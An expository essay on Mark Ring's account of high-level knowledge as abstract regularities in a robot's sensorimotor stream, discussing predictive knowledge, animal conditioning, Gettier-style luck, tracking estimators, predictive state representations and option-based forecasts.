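# High-level knowledge as abstract regularities in an agent's sensorimotor data

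## Ring's description of high-level knowledge

In artificial intelligence, high-level knowledge is knowledge of things like walls, rooms and the softness of pillows, which a machine has to infer from individual sensor readings. Researchers have no agreed definition of it. Mark Ring described it informally in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021). An agent has high-level knowledge, by his description, if it can find and use statistical patterns that are based on its raw sensory and motor signals but are more abstract than those signals. Ring is an AI researcher who has worked since the early 1990s on continual learning, the study of machines that keep building new skills and knowledge from old ones for as long as they run.

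### A robot in a hallway

Ring asks the reader to imagine a small wheeled robot with a camera and a finger. A contact sensor on the fingertip outputs 1 if the finger touched something during the last time step and 0 otherwise. The camera covers 30 degrees of the view ahead and outputs an array of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step the robot carries out one of five commands: roll forward, roll backward, turn 30 degrees left, turn 30 degrees right, or extend the finger. Ring shuffles the pixels so that their order carries no information about their positions in space. The robot starts with no information about which signals are visual, or even that it has two sensors rather than one.

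Someone looking down at this robot in a hallway sees two long walls, but the robot gets only a 0 and a list of pixel values. No particular list could amount to knowing that it is in a hallway. The list changes when the robot turns and again in the next hallway, and a robot with its camera up against a wall gets much the same picture in a hallway as in a kitchen. To know that it is in a hallway, the robot must know something that holds across many different readings and that no single reading contains. Ring's account of this knowledge, which he reaches only in the tenth layer of a long construction, is roughly that the robot expects to meet a wall soon if it turns and rolls to either side, and much later if it rolls ahead or back.

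The terms for describing such a machine come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. An *agent* is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and can learn from both. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one time step (here the touch reading and the pixels), and an *action* is a command to the motors. Observations and actions alternate for as long as the robot runs, and together they form the *sensorimotor stream*, which is all the robot has to learn from.

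A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough to determine, together with the chosen action, the probabilities of what comes next. The robot's observation is far from complete enough, because its camera covers only a twelfth of the circle around it. Ring therefore gives the robot an estimate of its state, made up of its latest observation and its current predictions. The parenthesis in his title presumably refers to the fact that this estimate consists largely of what the robot knows.

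A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always roll forward" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the five commands at random". An *expected value* is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the finger would meet a wall in eight out of ten situations that the robot cannot tell apart. The expected touch reading after extending it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For a signal that is always 0 or 1, the expected value is the probability of a 1. If rolling forward leads to a barrier after 4 steps half the time and after 10 steps the other half, the expected number of steps is 7. This number depends on the policy, since a robot that chose its commands at random from the same spot would usually need far longer.

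### What Ring wrote

Ring describes knowledge as an agent's ability to "detect and exploit statistical regularities in its sensorimotor stream". A regularity is a statistical dependence that makes some of the stream predictable from the rest. Some of his examples come from infancy. A baby cries and someone picks it up, or it drinks and its stomach feels full. After enough repetitions, the baby learns to expect the second event after the first.

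Ring uses "low-level knowledge" to mean statements about the raw signals, such as a prediction of the observation that directly follows an action ("If the finger goes out now, the touch sensor will give a 1"). High-level knowledge consists of statements about abstractions, which he describes as "regularities based on but removed from the raw sensory or motor signals". His main example is an agent that knows how the walls or rooms around it are arranged. His other examples include how smooth glass is, how soft a pillow is, how a house is divided into rooms, an apple's crunch, a person's smile, and what a pianist has learned to do at the piano. People can discuss all of these without mentioning sensations, but Ring maintains that each corresponds to regularities in the sensorimotor stream. He later argues this in detail for the rooms but only asserts it for the smile and the piano.

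Ring would have preferred to give a formal definition of high-level knowledge, but he thinks a complete, formal and uncontroversial one might take about as much work as developing an equally complete, formal and uncontroversial method for representing it. He comes closest to a definition when he calls an abstraction a feature or function of the sensorimotor stream, with greater abstraction generally resulting from a deeper layering of features.

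That is a fair reason for a paper about representation to move on, but without a formal definition, the reader has to rely on their own sense of what is abstract. Ring's demonstration is a thought experiment in which he designs the robot's predictions by hand and asks the reader to judge whether they capture high-level knowledge. It is hard to say what result would have counted as failure. Ring is suitably cautious and finds it not unreasonable to conclude that the predictions succeed.

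Ring's wording is also imprecise in ways that matter. Ring defines knowledge in general as an ability, but low-level and high-level knowledge as statements, which are a different kind of thing. Earlier in the same paper, Ring endorses another definition, in which knowledge is a representation that captures useful regularities of the environment and so allows accurate prediction of the consequences of actions, despite incomplete information. This definition also requires usefulness and accuracy, and it refers to regularities in the world that produces the stream rather than in the stream itself. Regularities in the stream can differ from those in the world, as the example of a robot with poor habits will show below.

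### The problem it answers

Ring began the paper in 2010 with Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, and traces it to work the two started in 2004. It reached roughly its present state in 2013. Ring put it online in December 2021 with only small corrections and warned that parts of it were out of date. Its remarks about what AI systems can and cannot do therefore describe the field as of about 2013.

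The paper belongs to a line of research called predictive knowledge. According to *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), predictive knowledge agents describe the world by making many predictions that depend on their own behaviour, then relate these predictions to one another to express more abstract aspects of their surroundings. Sutton states the underlying thesis in his lecture slides as "to know is to predict experience". The main difficulty, which *Making Meaning* (2019) refers to as the "abstraction gap", is getting from predictions to general concepts. Ring's robot is an attempt to cross that gap in one worked case.

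Ring's example of how AI had gone wrong is CYC, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its founder, Lenat (1995), compared it to an expert system whose domain is all everyday objects and actions. One of the assertions he listed is that you have to be awake to eat. According to Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the people who enter the knowledge are typically philosophy PhDs trained in translating ordinary language into a formal one. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues report in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* that by mid-2004 the system held more than 2.2 million facts and rules about more than 250,000 terms.

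And yet CYC had to ask. Ring came across a website on which the project invited visitors to confirm statements that the system could not settle for itself. Some concerned plain facts, such as whether Aramaic is spoken in Syria, and there CYC merely lacked a piece of information. Others were of another sort:

- Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows.
- Most balloons are taller than most cages.
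- Most hominids are heavier than most lions.

Almost anyone can judge these by imagining picking the object up, even people who have never weighed a cane or read what one weighs. Ring concludes that CYC lacks experience with the real world, by which he means the stream of raw sensory input and motor output.

An account by CYC's builders fits his observation. Witbrock and colleagues built a "typical size harvester", which ten participants used to enter the usual sizes of objects and found dull. They also had lightly trained reviewers judge 900 sentences that the system had proposed as plausible. CYC could reject some bad entries automatically, such as the claim that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture, because its knowledge base already included the rule that no animal is a manufactured product. But this check only catches claims that contradict the knowledge base, and a false claim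 about canes and pillows may not contradict anything in it.

The example does not clearly prove Ring's diagnosis, because a long enough table of typical weights would settle the question of canes and pillows with no experience at all. The size harvester was a way of compiling such a table for sizes. But no table provides a way to find its own wrong entries, which was the central point of a short note by Sutton (2001), written nine years before the collaboration began. If a robot labels something a doorway, cannot get through it, and has no way to detect that failure and connect it with the label, only people can correct the mistake. A robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can improve its own recognition of chairs. This seems a better argument than the canes for tying knowledge to the sensorimotor stream, since it holds however many facts the designers have typed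 in. It also gives a reason to care about the robot in the hallway, because that robot could test the label "hallway" by rolling.

Ring's use of "high-level knowledge" is also ambiguous when he applies it to CYC. In a footnote he writes that systems like CYC have only high-level knowledge, with no connection to the sensorimotor stream, while reinforcement-learning systems generally have little beyond predictions of what they will observe next. But in the main text he says that high-level knowledge concerns regularities based on the raw signals, and by that description CYC has none. He evidently uses the phrase in an everyday sense for CYC, meaning knowledge about abstract matters, and in a narrower sense for his robot, which requires a connection to the signals. His description is meant to capture the narrower sense. CYC's later history does little to settle whether that sense is the right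 one. Yuxi Liu, in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimates that the project produced about 30 million assertions and took about 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Liu judges that it failed, but a project of that size can fail for many reasons.

The idea of building knowledge up from the senses is much older than Ring's paper. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children construct their understanding of reality in stages that begin with sensorimotor interaction, and in the 1970s Michael Cunningham and Joseph Becker both designed models of intelligence based on similar ideas. In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) proposed a program that constructs new elements of representation as it learns, and sketched how it might come to recognise that objects persist when nobody perceives them. Ring credits Drescher's "schema mechanism" with a few clear levels of abstraction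 but doubts that it could support many more. He says that his own program from the 1990s, CHILD, could stack up any number of levels, but that it isn't clear they could represent much.

### Four parts that need examination

Ring's description rests on four expressions, and each could mean more than one thing.

Ring does not specify what has to happen inside an agent for the agent itself to *detect* a regularity. An engineer with a log of the robot's readings might notice that a certain pattern of pixels nearly always precedes a 1 from the finger. The engineer would then have detected a regularity in the robot's stream, even if nothing in the robot had changed.

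To *exploit* a regularity could mean actually using it or only being able to use it. Ring mentions making plans and choosing intelligent actions as things an agent might do with its knowledge, and since he calls knowledge an ability, he probably means only that the agent can use the regularity. A robot that could find its way to the end of the hallway but never has reason to go there presumably knows the way. On the other hand, a designer could build the robot to back off whenever the touch sensor gives a 1. The robot would then exploit, from its first day, a regularity that the designer found.

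The term *regularity* is also ambiguous. The robot's finger can touch a wall only when extended, so if the robot never extends it, the touch sensor will always read 0. These readings are perfectly predictable, but the pattern comes from the robot's habits and carries no information about where the walls are. Whether such a pattern should count depends on which of Ring's two definitions one uses, the one about regularities in the stream or the one about regularities of the environment.

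The main difficulty is the phrase *removed from the raw signals*, a metaphor of distance that Ring does not explain how to measure. His examples differ widely in this distance. The crunch of an apple lasts a second and is closely tied to a particular sound, while the layout of a house takes many minutes of travel to check and has no characteristic sensation. The average brightness of the camera image is also based on the raw signals without being identical to any of them, but few people would call it high-level knowledge. A definition would have to specify what the distance consists of and how much of it is enough.

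## When detecting and using a regularity counts as knowledge

Ring describes knowledge as an ability to detect and exploit regularities, so an agent that did only one would presumably lack knowledge. Animals sometimes do only one, and these cases help settle what "detect" and "exploit" should mean.

### A relation learned before it is of any use

Psychologists have studied one such case since 1939, when W. J. Brogden described *sensory preconditioning*. An animal learns that two events go together, but its behaviour shows this only after one of the events has come to matter. Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, produced the effect in rats. The rats first heard a sound followed by a light, neither of which mattered to them. A day later they saw the light four times, each time with a brief shock to the feet. Two or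 three days later, the experimenters played the sound alone, and the rats froze, as rats do when they expect danger, even though the sound had never been paired with a shock.

Other rats received just as many sounds and lights, but several minutes apart. They froze much less at the sound, so a general fear of sudden signals cannot explain the result. The difference between the groups was also larger after 32 presentations than after 8. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* cites demonstrations of this kind of learning in adult flies and bees, which suggests that it does not require a large brain.

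On the day between the pairings and the shocks, the rats had detected a regularity but had no use for it. *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats’ gustatory sensory preconditioning* calls such an association "behaviourally silent". This case favours the weaker reading of "exploit", on which the agent only needs to be able to use the regularity if an occasion arises. If exploiting a regularity required actually using it, the rats would have come to know how the sound and the light were related only when the shocks began, even though the shocks taught them nothing about that relation.

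Wong and colleagues paired a sound with a light, then paired the light with shocks. Just before the shocks, they gave some rats a drug that blocks learning in the perirhinal cortex, a brain region that stores the relation between sound and light. Among rats that had received only 8 sound-light pairings, those given the drug later froze less at the sound, though they feared the light as much as the others did. After 32 pairings, the drug did not have this effect. In *Integrating past experiences*, Leir and Gardner (2025) explain the difference by when the rat connects the sound with the shock. After brief training, the light brings the sound to mind during the shocks, and the rat makes the connection then. After long training, the rat makes the connection only when it hears the sound again, which reminds it of the light. Wong and colleagues suspect that longer training teaches the rats the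 order of the two events, so that the light no longer brings the sound to mind. Leir and Gardner regard that as still unproven.

*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reports that when the experiment uses food instead of shock, an animal's response to the light depends on how much it currently values the food, and that the response disappears if the tone that linked the light to the food stops predicting food. The animal therefore seems to have learned relations that it can combine, not just a fixed response.

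These experiments also show that a regularity can be present in an animal's sensorimotor stream without the animal detecting it. *How common is a common error term?* (Todd and Holmes, 2022) reviews a study in which rats first learned that a signal A preceded a sound X. The rats then received A together with a new signal C, followed by X, and two other new signals, E and F, also followed by X. After the experimenters paired X with food, the rats responded less to C than to F. A had already led the rats to expect X when C appeared, so they learned little about C. At least in these rats, detecting a regularity seems to require that it change what the animal expects.

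### Reflexes and copied predictions

A dog salivates when food enters its mouth. Food in the mouth usually precedes swallowing, and saliva makes swallowing easier, so the reflex exploits a regularity. *The Basic Findings In Classical Conditioning* describes such reflexes as having "unlearned, innately determined triggers", so the dog did not have to detect the regularity itself. Natural selection built the reflex into the dog, just as the designer built the response into the robot that backs away from every contact. Ring's description excludes both cases because it requires the agent to detect the regularity as well as exploit it.

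This conclusion about the reflex seems right, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Suppose an engineer copies everything a trained robot has learned into a new robot of the same build. The new robot has not detected anything yet, but from its first step it makes the same predictions as the old one, plans with them equally well, and corrects them equally fast when the furniture moves. It would be odd to say that only the old robot knows its way around the house.

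Ring lists several qualities that knowledge should have. The agent should construct it through interaction with the world, further experience should be able to modify it, and interaction should be able to verify it. The new robot meets the last two conditions but not the first. A simple reflex fails those last two, because the dog salivates whether or not it gets to swallow, and a failure to swallow does not correct the reflex. The agent's ability to tell when the regularity holds and when it fails therefore probably matters more than whether the agent once discovered it. Sutton found the same ability missing in a robot that cannot discover its own mistake about a doorway.

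### Being right by luck

A robot that outputs random numbers as predictions will sometimes get one exactly right. Ring's description excludes these lucky guesses because the robot has not detected a regularity. But luck can also help an agent that does meet the description, and philosophers have studied such cases at length.

On the traditional account, knowledge is *justified true belief*: a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Justification is required in order to exclude lucky guesses. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Alex Kearney and Patrick Pilarski apply this account to predictive agents and illustrate the belief requirement with blindsight. Patients with blindsight do better than chance on certain visual tasks but do not believe that their reports are accurate, so on the traditional account they lack knowledge. Ring's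 description does not require belief, so these patients would apparently count as having knowledge, since they detect and use something in what reaches their eyes. Kearney and Pilarski leave belief aside and discuss only truth and justification. That is sensible for robots, because it is hard to say what a robot's beliefs would be beyond the predictions it acts on.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows that the traditional account of knowledge does not rule out beliefs that are true by luck. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he does not know it, because his evidence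 was about Jones, and the conclusion is true of Smith only by luck.

Smith reasoned from a falsehood, but Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described a case without any such mistake. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn in plain view, and correctly calls it a barn. Unknown to him, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, though he has not come across any yet. Most people will say that Henry does not know it is a barn, although they would have said he did if there had been no façades. Goldman points out that Henry's evidence is the same either way, so evidence cannot account for the difference.

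Goldman's explanation is that knowing something requires being able to distinguish the situation in which it is true from relevant situations in which it is false. Henry would also have called a façade in the same place a barn. For Goldman, a way of forming beliefs is reliable only if it gives true beliefs in actual situations and also does so, or at least avoids false ones, in relevant situations that might have occurred.

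Ring's robot could end up in Henry's position. It might be in a building where nearly everything that looks like a wall is a projected image that its finger would go straight through, but by chance it has met only solid walls. In its sensorimotor stream, the visual pattern of a wall seen close up has always gone with a touch when it extends its finger. The robot has detected this regularity and exploits it to predict, correctly, that it will feel a touch at the next solid wall. This is all that Ring's description requires. By Goldman's standard, however, the robot does not know that there is a wall within reach, because it would have made the same prediction in front of an image. Detecting and exploiting a regularity in the stream is therefore not sufficient for knowledge of the surroundings, even when the resulting prediction is true.

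### Why low error is not enough

Engineers usually judge a robot's predictions by their accuracy, and they might hope that an accurate prediction counts as both true and justified. Most of these predictions are *general value functions*, which Ring calls *forecasts*. A forecast estimates the future total of a signal, provided the agent behaves in a specified way. An engineer can check it by waiting a while, adding up the signal's actual values, and comparing the total with the forecast.

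In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski accept that low error is evidence that a prediction is true, but deny that it is enough to justify the prediction. Even random output is sometimes exactly right, so low error on a single step means little. Low error over a longer period means more, but someone has to choose which period or set of situations to count. No robot can visit every possible situation, and Kearney and Pilarski see nothing in the world that favours one choice over another.

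Goldman faced much the same difficulty. He asked whether Henry's knowledge would be in danger if the only façades were in Sweden, and he left open whether there is a correct set of alternatives to consider. This is perhaps less of a problem for an engineer than for a philosopher. An engineer can choose the situations that matter for the robot's work and test the robot in those, as long as everyone remembers that the verdict depends on the choice.

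Kearney and Pilarski's other objection comes from data recorded while a person operated a robotic arm in a manipulation task. They compared two predictions of the angle of the arm's elbow motor. Both used the same learning method, settings and discount factor. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives each reading 1 per cent less weight than the one before it, so both predictions covered roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The predictions differed only in their features, the numbers that the method computed from the sensor readings and used as inputs. With one set of features, the prediction rose and fell before the signal did. With the other, it merely followed the signal. A predictor like the second, which repeats the latest value of a signal instead of anticipating the next, is a *tracking estimator*. The tracking estimator had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

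A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose an agent predicts its next touch reading 100 times, and the reading changes once, from 0 to 1. A tracking estimator is wrong only at the change, by 1, so its total error is 1 whether or not we square the errors. Another estimator predicts 0.2 before every 0 and 0.8 before every 1. It is off by 0.2 each time, so its total error is 20, or 4 if we square the errors. The tracking estimator looks far better, but it gives no warning of the contact. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) make the same point in *What's a good prediction?* with an imaginary signal that jumps between 0 and 1. They add that if the signal stands for a collision, identifying the collision after it has happened is no help.

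I would not describe the trouble with the tracking estimator as bad luck, though, and in this it differs from Henry's trouble.

It would come close to the right value in almost any situation where the arm moves slowly. But it can't distinguish an arm that is about to bend from one that is about to stay still, because it gives the same output for both. This fault therefore shows up under Goldman's test of discrimination, even though it is hidden in the average error. It would also show up in an error score restricted to the moments around each change. In the touch calculation, for example, the tracking estimator is off by 1 at the change, while the competing estimator is off by only 0.2.

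### The walls of a Minecraft pen

A tracking estimator is at least nearly right, but it may still cause problems when an agent builds further predictions on it. Kearney and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent was in a square pen, 30 by 30 blocks, with walls two blocks high. Each wall had a base of its own colour and a silver column in the middle. The agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels from a 320 by 480 image, along with a signal for whether it was touching something.

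The experiment simplifies part of Ring's thought experiment. The agent had to learn to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out, so that it could detect a wall without reaching out each time. It also had to learn to predict what this touch prediction would become if it turned left or right, which amounts to predicting whether there is a wall on either side.

Kearney and colleagues trained two versions of the touch prediction. One used a large set of features computed from the agent's observations, and the other had a single input that was always 1. Each version multiplies every input by a learned number, its *weight*, and adds up the results, so the second version's prediction equals its one weight. At any given moment, that prediction is the same for every view of the room. It changes only as learning raises the weight after a touch and lowers it after a miss, so it tracks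 recent outcomes.

They then trained touch-left and touch-right predictions on each version. All of these later predictions had adequate features, including the pixels, and differed only in which touch prediction they had to anticipate. The experiment ran for 250,000 steps and 30 independent trials.

The agent was often doing something else while it learned about reaching and turning, so Kearney and colleagues used an error measure suited to that situation, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate (RUPEE). By this measure, the touch prediction with the constant input did better than the one with visual features. The touch-left and touch-right predictions built on the constant-input prediction did slightly worse than those built on the visual one, but the gap was so small that a designer could hardly have used it to choose between them.

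The predictions themselves looked very different. Kearney and colleagues examined 150 occasions on which the agent approached a wall and then turned left, which put the wall on its right. When touch-left and touch-right were built on the constant-input prediction, touch-right signalled a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and touch-left signalled a wall on the left even as the agent turned so that there was none. The constant-input prediction does not change when the view changes, so if it is high before a turn, it is still high just after. An agent that learns to anticipate this prediction learns mostly whether it has touched something lately, which has little to do with what is on its left. The predictions built on visual features were closer to the truth.

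The experiment is convincing about the damage, but it is weaker evidence against accuracy than the paper suggests. RUPEE estimates roughly how far a prediction still is from the best one its own features allow, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that a low value does not imply accuracy. With a single constant input, the best possible prediction is one fixed number, and RUPEE can approach zero as long as recent overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Comparing the two touch predictions by RUPEE therefore doesn't show which is more accurate. Accuracy did separate the good later predictions from the bad when Kearney and colleagues compared them with the real positions of the walls, but a robot outside a toy world has no such record to consult. The robot arm is the better example of a conflict between accuracy and anticipation, because there the tracking estimator had the lower error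 against the actual signal.

### Looking at what the learner relies on

As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learning process and asking how relevant a prediction's features are to its task. They adapted a method that gives every weight its own *step size*, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. If successive corrections to a weight go in the same direction, the method increases its step size, because one larger correction could have replaced them. If the corrections overshoot, the method reduces the step size. A weight that has settled should end up with a small step size.

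Step sizes alone did not solve the problem, because late in training they were much the same for both touch predictions. They did distinguish the later touch-left and touch-right predictions. The average step size stayed near 0.25 throughout for those built on the constant-input version, but shrank for those built on visual features. Kearney and colleagues then divided the size of each weight by its step size. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.8 scores 80 and a weight of 0.1 scores 10. A feature scores high when its weight is large and has stopped changing. This score separated the good from the bad predictions at both levels, because the weight on the constant input stayed low.

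The remedy is attractive because an agent can compute the score as it goes along, without knowing where the walls are. But the evidence for it comes from one simple room, and Kearney and colleagues arrived at the final formula after step sizes alone had failed to separate the touch predictions. The score also may not identify tracking estimators in general. The one in Minecraft had a low score because its only input was a constant. Suppose its input had been the latest touch reading instead. Whenever that reading was 1, a wall would have been within reach, so the weight could have become large and stable, and the score high. The prediction would still have given no warning of a wall that the agent had not yet touched.

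The step sizes of the later predictions seem more promising than the combined score. They failed to shrink when the agent tried to build on a bad touch prediction, so they give evidence about how well the agent can use a prediction, even if only for further learning. This evidence is limited, because an agent might also learn to predict a perfectly regular signal that tells it nothing about walls. The robot that never extends its finger always reads 0, so it would very easily learn to predict its next touch reading.

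### Whether knowledge has to be useful

Ring's other definition looks stronger given these cases. It refers to useful regularities in the environment and requires accurate predictions "despite incomplete information". The constant-input touch prediction fails it, because the agent cannot use that prediction to foresee what would happen if it reached out from a new position. The robot among projected images also fails it, at least if we count the images it has not yet encountered, because the regularity it relies on holds in its past stream but not in the building. The phrase "despite incomplete information" serves part of the purpose of Goldman's relevant alternatives, because it requires the agent to be right about situations it has not already checked.

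However, "accurate" should be read loosely. Just before giving the definition, Ring remarks that our own picture of the world is useful even though it is inaccurate and vastly incomplete. If knowledge required exact predictions, people would have hardly any. It seems best to treat accuracy as a matter of degree and require enough of it to distinguish the situations that matter.

"Useful" is harder to defend as part of a definition. Ring calls usefulness perhaps the most critical quality of knowledge for an agent with its own desires and goals. The world contains far more regularities than any agent could store, so an agent that learned them indiscriminately would fill its memory with trivia. That is a reason to prefer some knowledge over other knowledge, but the trivia would still be knowledge. The rats that had learned the relation between the sound and the light had no use for it until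 the experimenters introduced the shock, and they might never have had one. If knowledge had to be useful, whether the rats knew the relation on the first day would depend on what the experimenters did on the second.

The relation was potentially useful all along, as a defender of the condition could reply, but almost any regularity might be useful to some agent with some goal. If potential usefulness were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing. The definition also doesn't need the condition to exclude tracking estimators. A tracking estimator of touch fails as knowledge of what the agent *could* touch because it doesn't distinguish a wall within reach from empty space until the agent makes contact. It might still work well as a record of what the agent last touched.

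The definition should require that the agent be *able* to use the regularity. Otherwise, a log of sensor readings that no part of the robot can consult would count as the robot's knowledge. Usefulness belongs in the evaluation, when a designer, or eventually the agent itself, decides which predictions are worth learning and keeping. Ring considers that decision an open problem and avoids it in his own construction by choosing every forecast by hand.

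## Low-level predictions and longer-range forecasts

Ring's example of low-level knowledge was a *one-step model*, which predicts the next observation from the present state and an action. For the robot in the hallway, the model would predict a touch reading and a full set of pixel values for each of the five commands.

This is the standard case of low-level knowledge partly because the robot can check the prediction directly against its sensor readings one time step after carrying out the command. Ring observes that models in robotics and reinforcement learning nearly always predict a single step, which he attributes to technical convenience. Such a model is convenient because, if it also predicts the next state, the robot can apply it repeatedly to predict as many steps ahead as needed.

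Ring objects that people seldom need to know what will happen exactly one step from now. A driver pulling out of a side street wants to know whether another car will hit them, not in which tenth of a second. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a robot that will bump into something within a few seconds if it keeps moving. A table of one-step transitions has no entry for that prediction, and working it out from the table may take a lot of computation. If each step has two possible outcomes, there are about a trillion possible sequences of forty steps.

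### A state made of predictions

A one-step model needs a state to start from, but the robot gets only observations. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, showed how an agent could make its state out of predictions. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "turn right, feel nothing, reach out, feel a touch". The prediction for a test is the probability that the test's observations occur in order if the agent takes the test's actions in order. A set of tests forms a *predictive state representation* (PSR) if their predictions are enough to work out the prediction for every other test. An agent that has these few predictions can therefore discard its record of past actions and observations.

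A robot simpler than Ring's might have a finger but no camera, turn 90 degrees at a time, and have a wall on exactly one of its four sides. Its state can be the list of answers to "If I turn right k times and reach out, will I feel something?" for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the wall straight ahead, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0). After one right turn, the wall is on the robot's left, three more right turns away, and the list is (0, 0, 0, 1). Each answer has moved one place to the left, and the first has moved to the end. The robot can update the list this way without a map, because "turn right once and reach out" before the turn is the same experiment as "reach out" after it.

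The list also works when the robot is unsure where the wall is. If the wall is equally likely to be on any side, all four answers are 0.25. If the robot then reaches out and feels nothing, it updates the answer for each test by dividing the probability of feeling nothing now and then passing that test by the probability of feeling nothing now. For the wall on the right, that is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The new list is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a right turn changes it to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

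Littman and colleagues describe a system that an agent can't predict correctly from any fixed-length record of recent events. The system has five positions in a row. The action *float* moves it one place left or right at random, and *reset* sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system is already at that end when it is reset, and 0 otherwise. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps can't distinguish ten floats from twenty, although the right predictions differ. But an agent needs to maintain only two predictions: the probability of a 1 if it resets now, and the probability of a 1 if it resets after one more float. Updating these two predictions requires a nonlinear rule. With a simpler,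 linear rule, the agent needs five tests. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear predictive state representation never needs more tests than the smallest conventional model of the same system has hidden states.

The robot with one wall can know that the wall is behind it, though no current reading shows this, so its list of predictions already goes beyond the next observation. Tests in the original PSR paper can be many steps long, so Ring's statement that nearly all work on PSRs dealt only with single-step predictions undersells that paper. But these tests are still limited, because each one fixes every action and the time of every observation in advance. No single test can express "If I keep rolling, I will hit something." The robot would need one test for a wall one step away, another for a wall two steps away, and so on. Littman and colleagues themselves suggested extending PSRs to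 *options*, which are ways of behaving that can last for a varying number of steps.

### Two thousand predictions on one robot

Another way to forecast beyond the next step is to predict a weighted sum of future readings. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) did this with the Critterbot, a custom-built mobile robot, in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. Psychologists use "nexting" to mean the way people and animals continually predict what is about to happen to them, and the paper cites sensory preconditioning as evidence of it in animals.

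The Critterbot followed the walls of a pen about two metres square, with a lamp on one edge, and completed a loop roughly every 40 seconds. Its 53 sensor readings covered light, nearby obstacles, acceleration and motor temperature, among other things. It updated 2,160 predictions ten times a second. Of these, 212 were for the 53 sensors, at four time scales each, and the rest were for 487 of the features it computed from the sensors.

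Each prediction was of a weighted sum of future readings: the next reading, plus γ times the one after, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where γ is the discount factor. Some predictions used a γ of 0, so that only the next reading counted. The others used 0.8, 0.95 or 0.9875. A prediction reaches roughly 1 / (1 − γ) steps ahead, so these three values correspond to 5, 20 and 80 steps, or 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. A full cycle of computation took 55 milliseconds on a laptop.

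The eight-second prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the reading did, so it was not just tracking the current reading. Modayil and colleagues compared it with the best prediction possible from the same features, which they calculated afterwards from 3 hours and 20 minutes of recorded data. By the end of the run, the learned prediction's error was almost as low as the best prediction's, and most of the improvement had come in the first 30 minutes. They also tested a predictor whose only input was always 1, like the one in the Minecraft pen, and it predicted the light that the robot went on to sense poorly.

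### Whether looking further ahead is enough

The eight-second prediction is still low-level knowledge, even though it is no longer about the next observation. It uses the same signal, features and learning rule as the 0.1-second prediction of the same sensor, and differs only in γ, which is 0.9875 instead of 0. If a longer time scale alone made knowledge high-level, changing γ would be enough to produce it. A prediction of a motor's temperature over the next hour would cover a much longer period, but it would still be about the readings of one thermometer.

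As γ grows, the prediction ignores details that the one-step prediction preserves, because many different sequences of light readings have the same weighted sum. This takes it slightly further from the raw signals, but it still does not pick out anything like a lamp or a wall. A long time scale also does not seem necessary for high-level knowledge, since the robot with one wall can check what is behind it with two turns and a reach.

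Perhaps what ends the prediction matters more. Horde, the architecture in the 2011 paper, consists of many small learners, called *demons*, that learn from the same stream of data. Each learns to make one prediction or achieve one goal. One demon predicted how many time steps, of about 30 milliseconds each, the Critterbot would take to reach an obstacle if it drove forward. Another predicted how many steps its wheels would need to stop. Both became accurate, and the stopping demon adapted when Sutton and colleagues lifted the robot off the carpet and then put it on a wood floor.

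These predictions end at an event rather than after a set time, and the obstacle demon seems closer to knowledge of the surroundings than the light prediction does. But its only input was the reading of the front infrared sensor, divided into 26 ranges, so in effect it learned a table of 26 numbers, one for each range. Ending a prediction at an event makes it possible to ask about walls, but a robot can answer with knowledge only slightly more abstract than the readings of a single sensor.

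### Options and forecasts

To predict up to an event, one has to specify how the agent behaves and when the prediction ends. Ring does this with an *option*, which has three parts:

- a policy π
- a start set I, which contains the states where the agent may begin the option
- a stopping probability β(s), which is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s

A *forecast* combines an option with two quantities to predict. The *cumulating value* c is a number that the agent collects on every step while it follows the option. The *termination value* z is a number that it collects once, in the state where the option stops. The value of the forecast in state s is the expected sum if the agent starts the option there:

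f(s) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k + z_k]

Here E is the expected value, and k is the step on which the option stops, which can vary between runs. This formula includes the c of the final step, as Sutton and colleagues' formula does. Ring's printed formula leaves out that last c, so a four-step walk would count as three. That looks like a mistake, since he describes the sum as the total number of steps.

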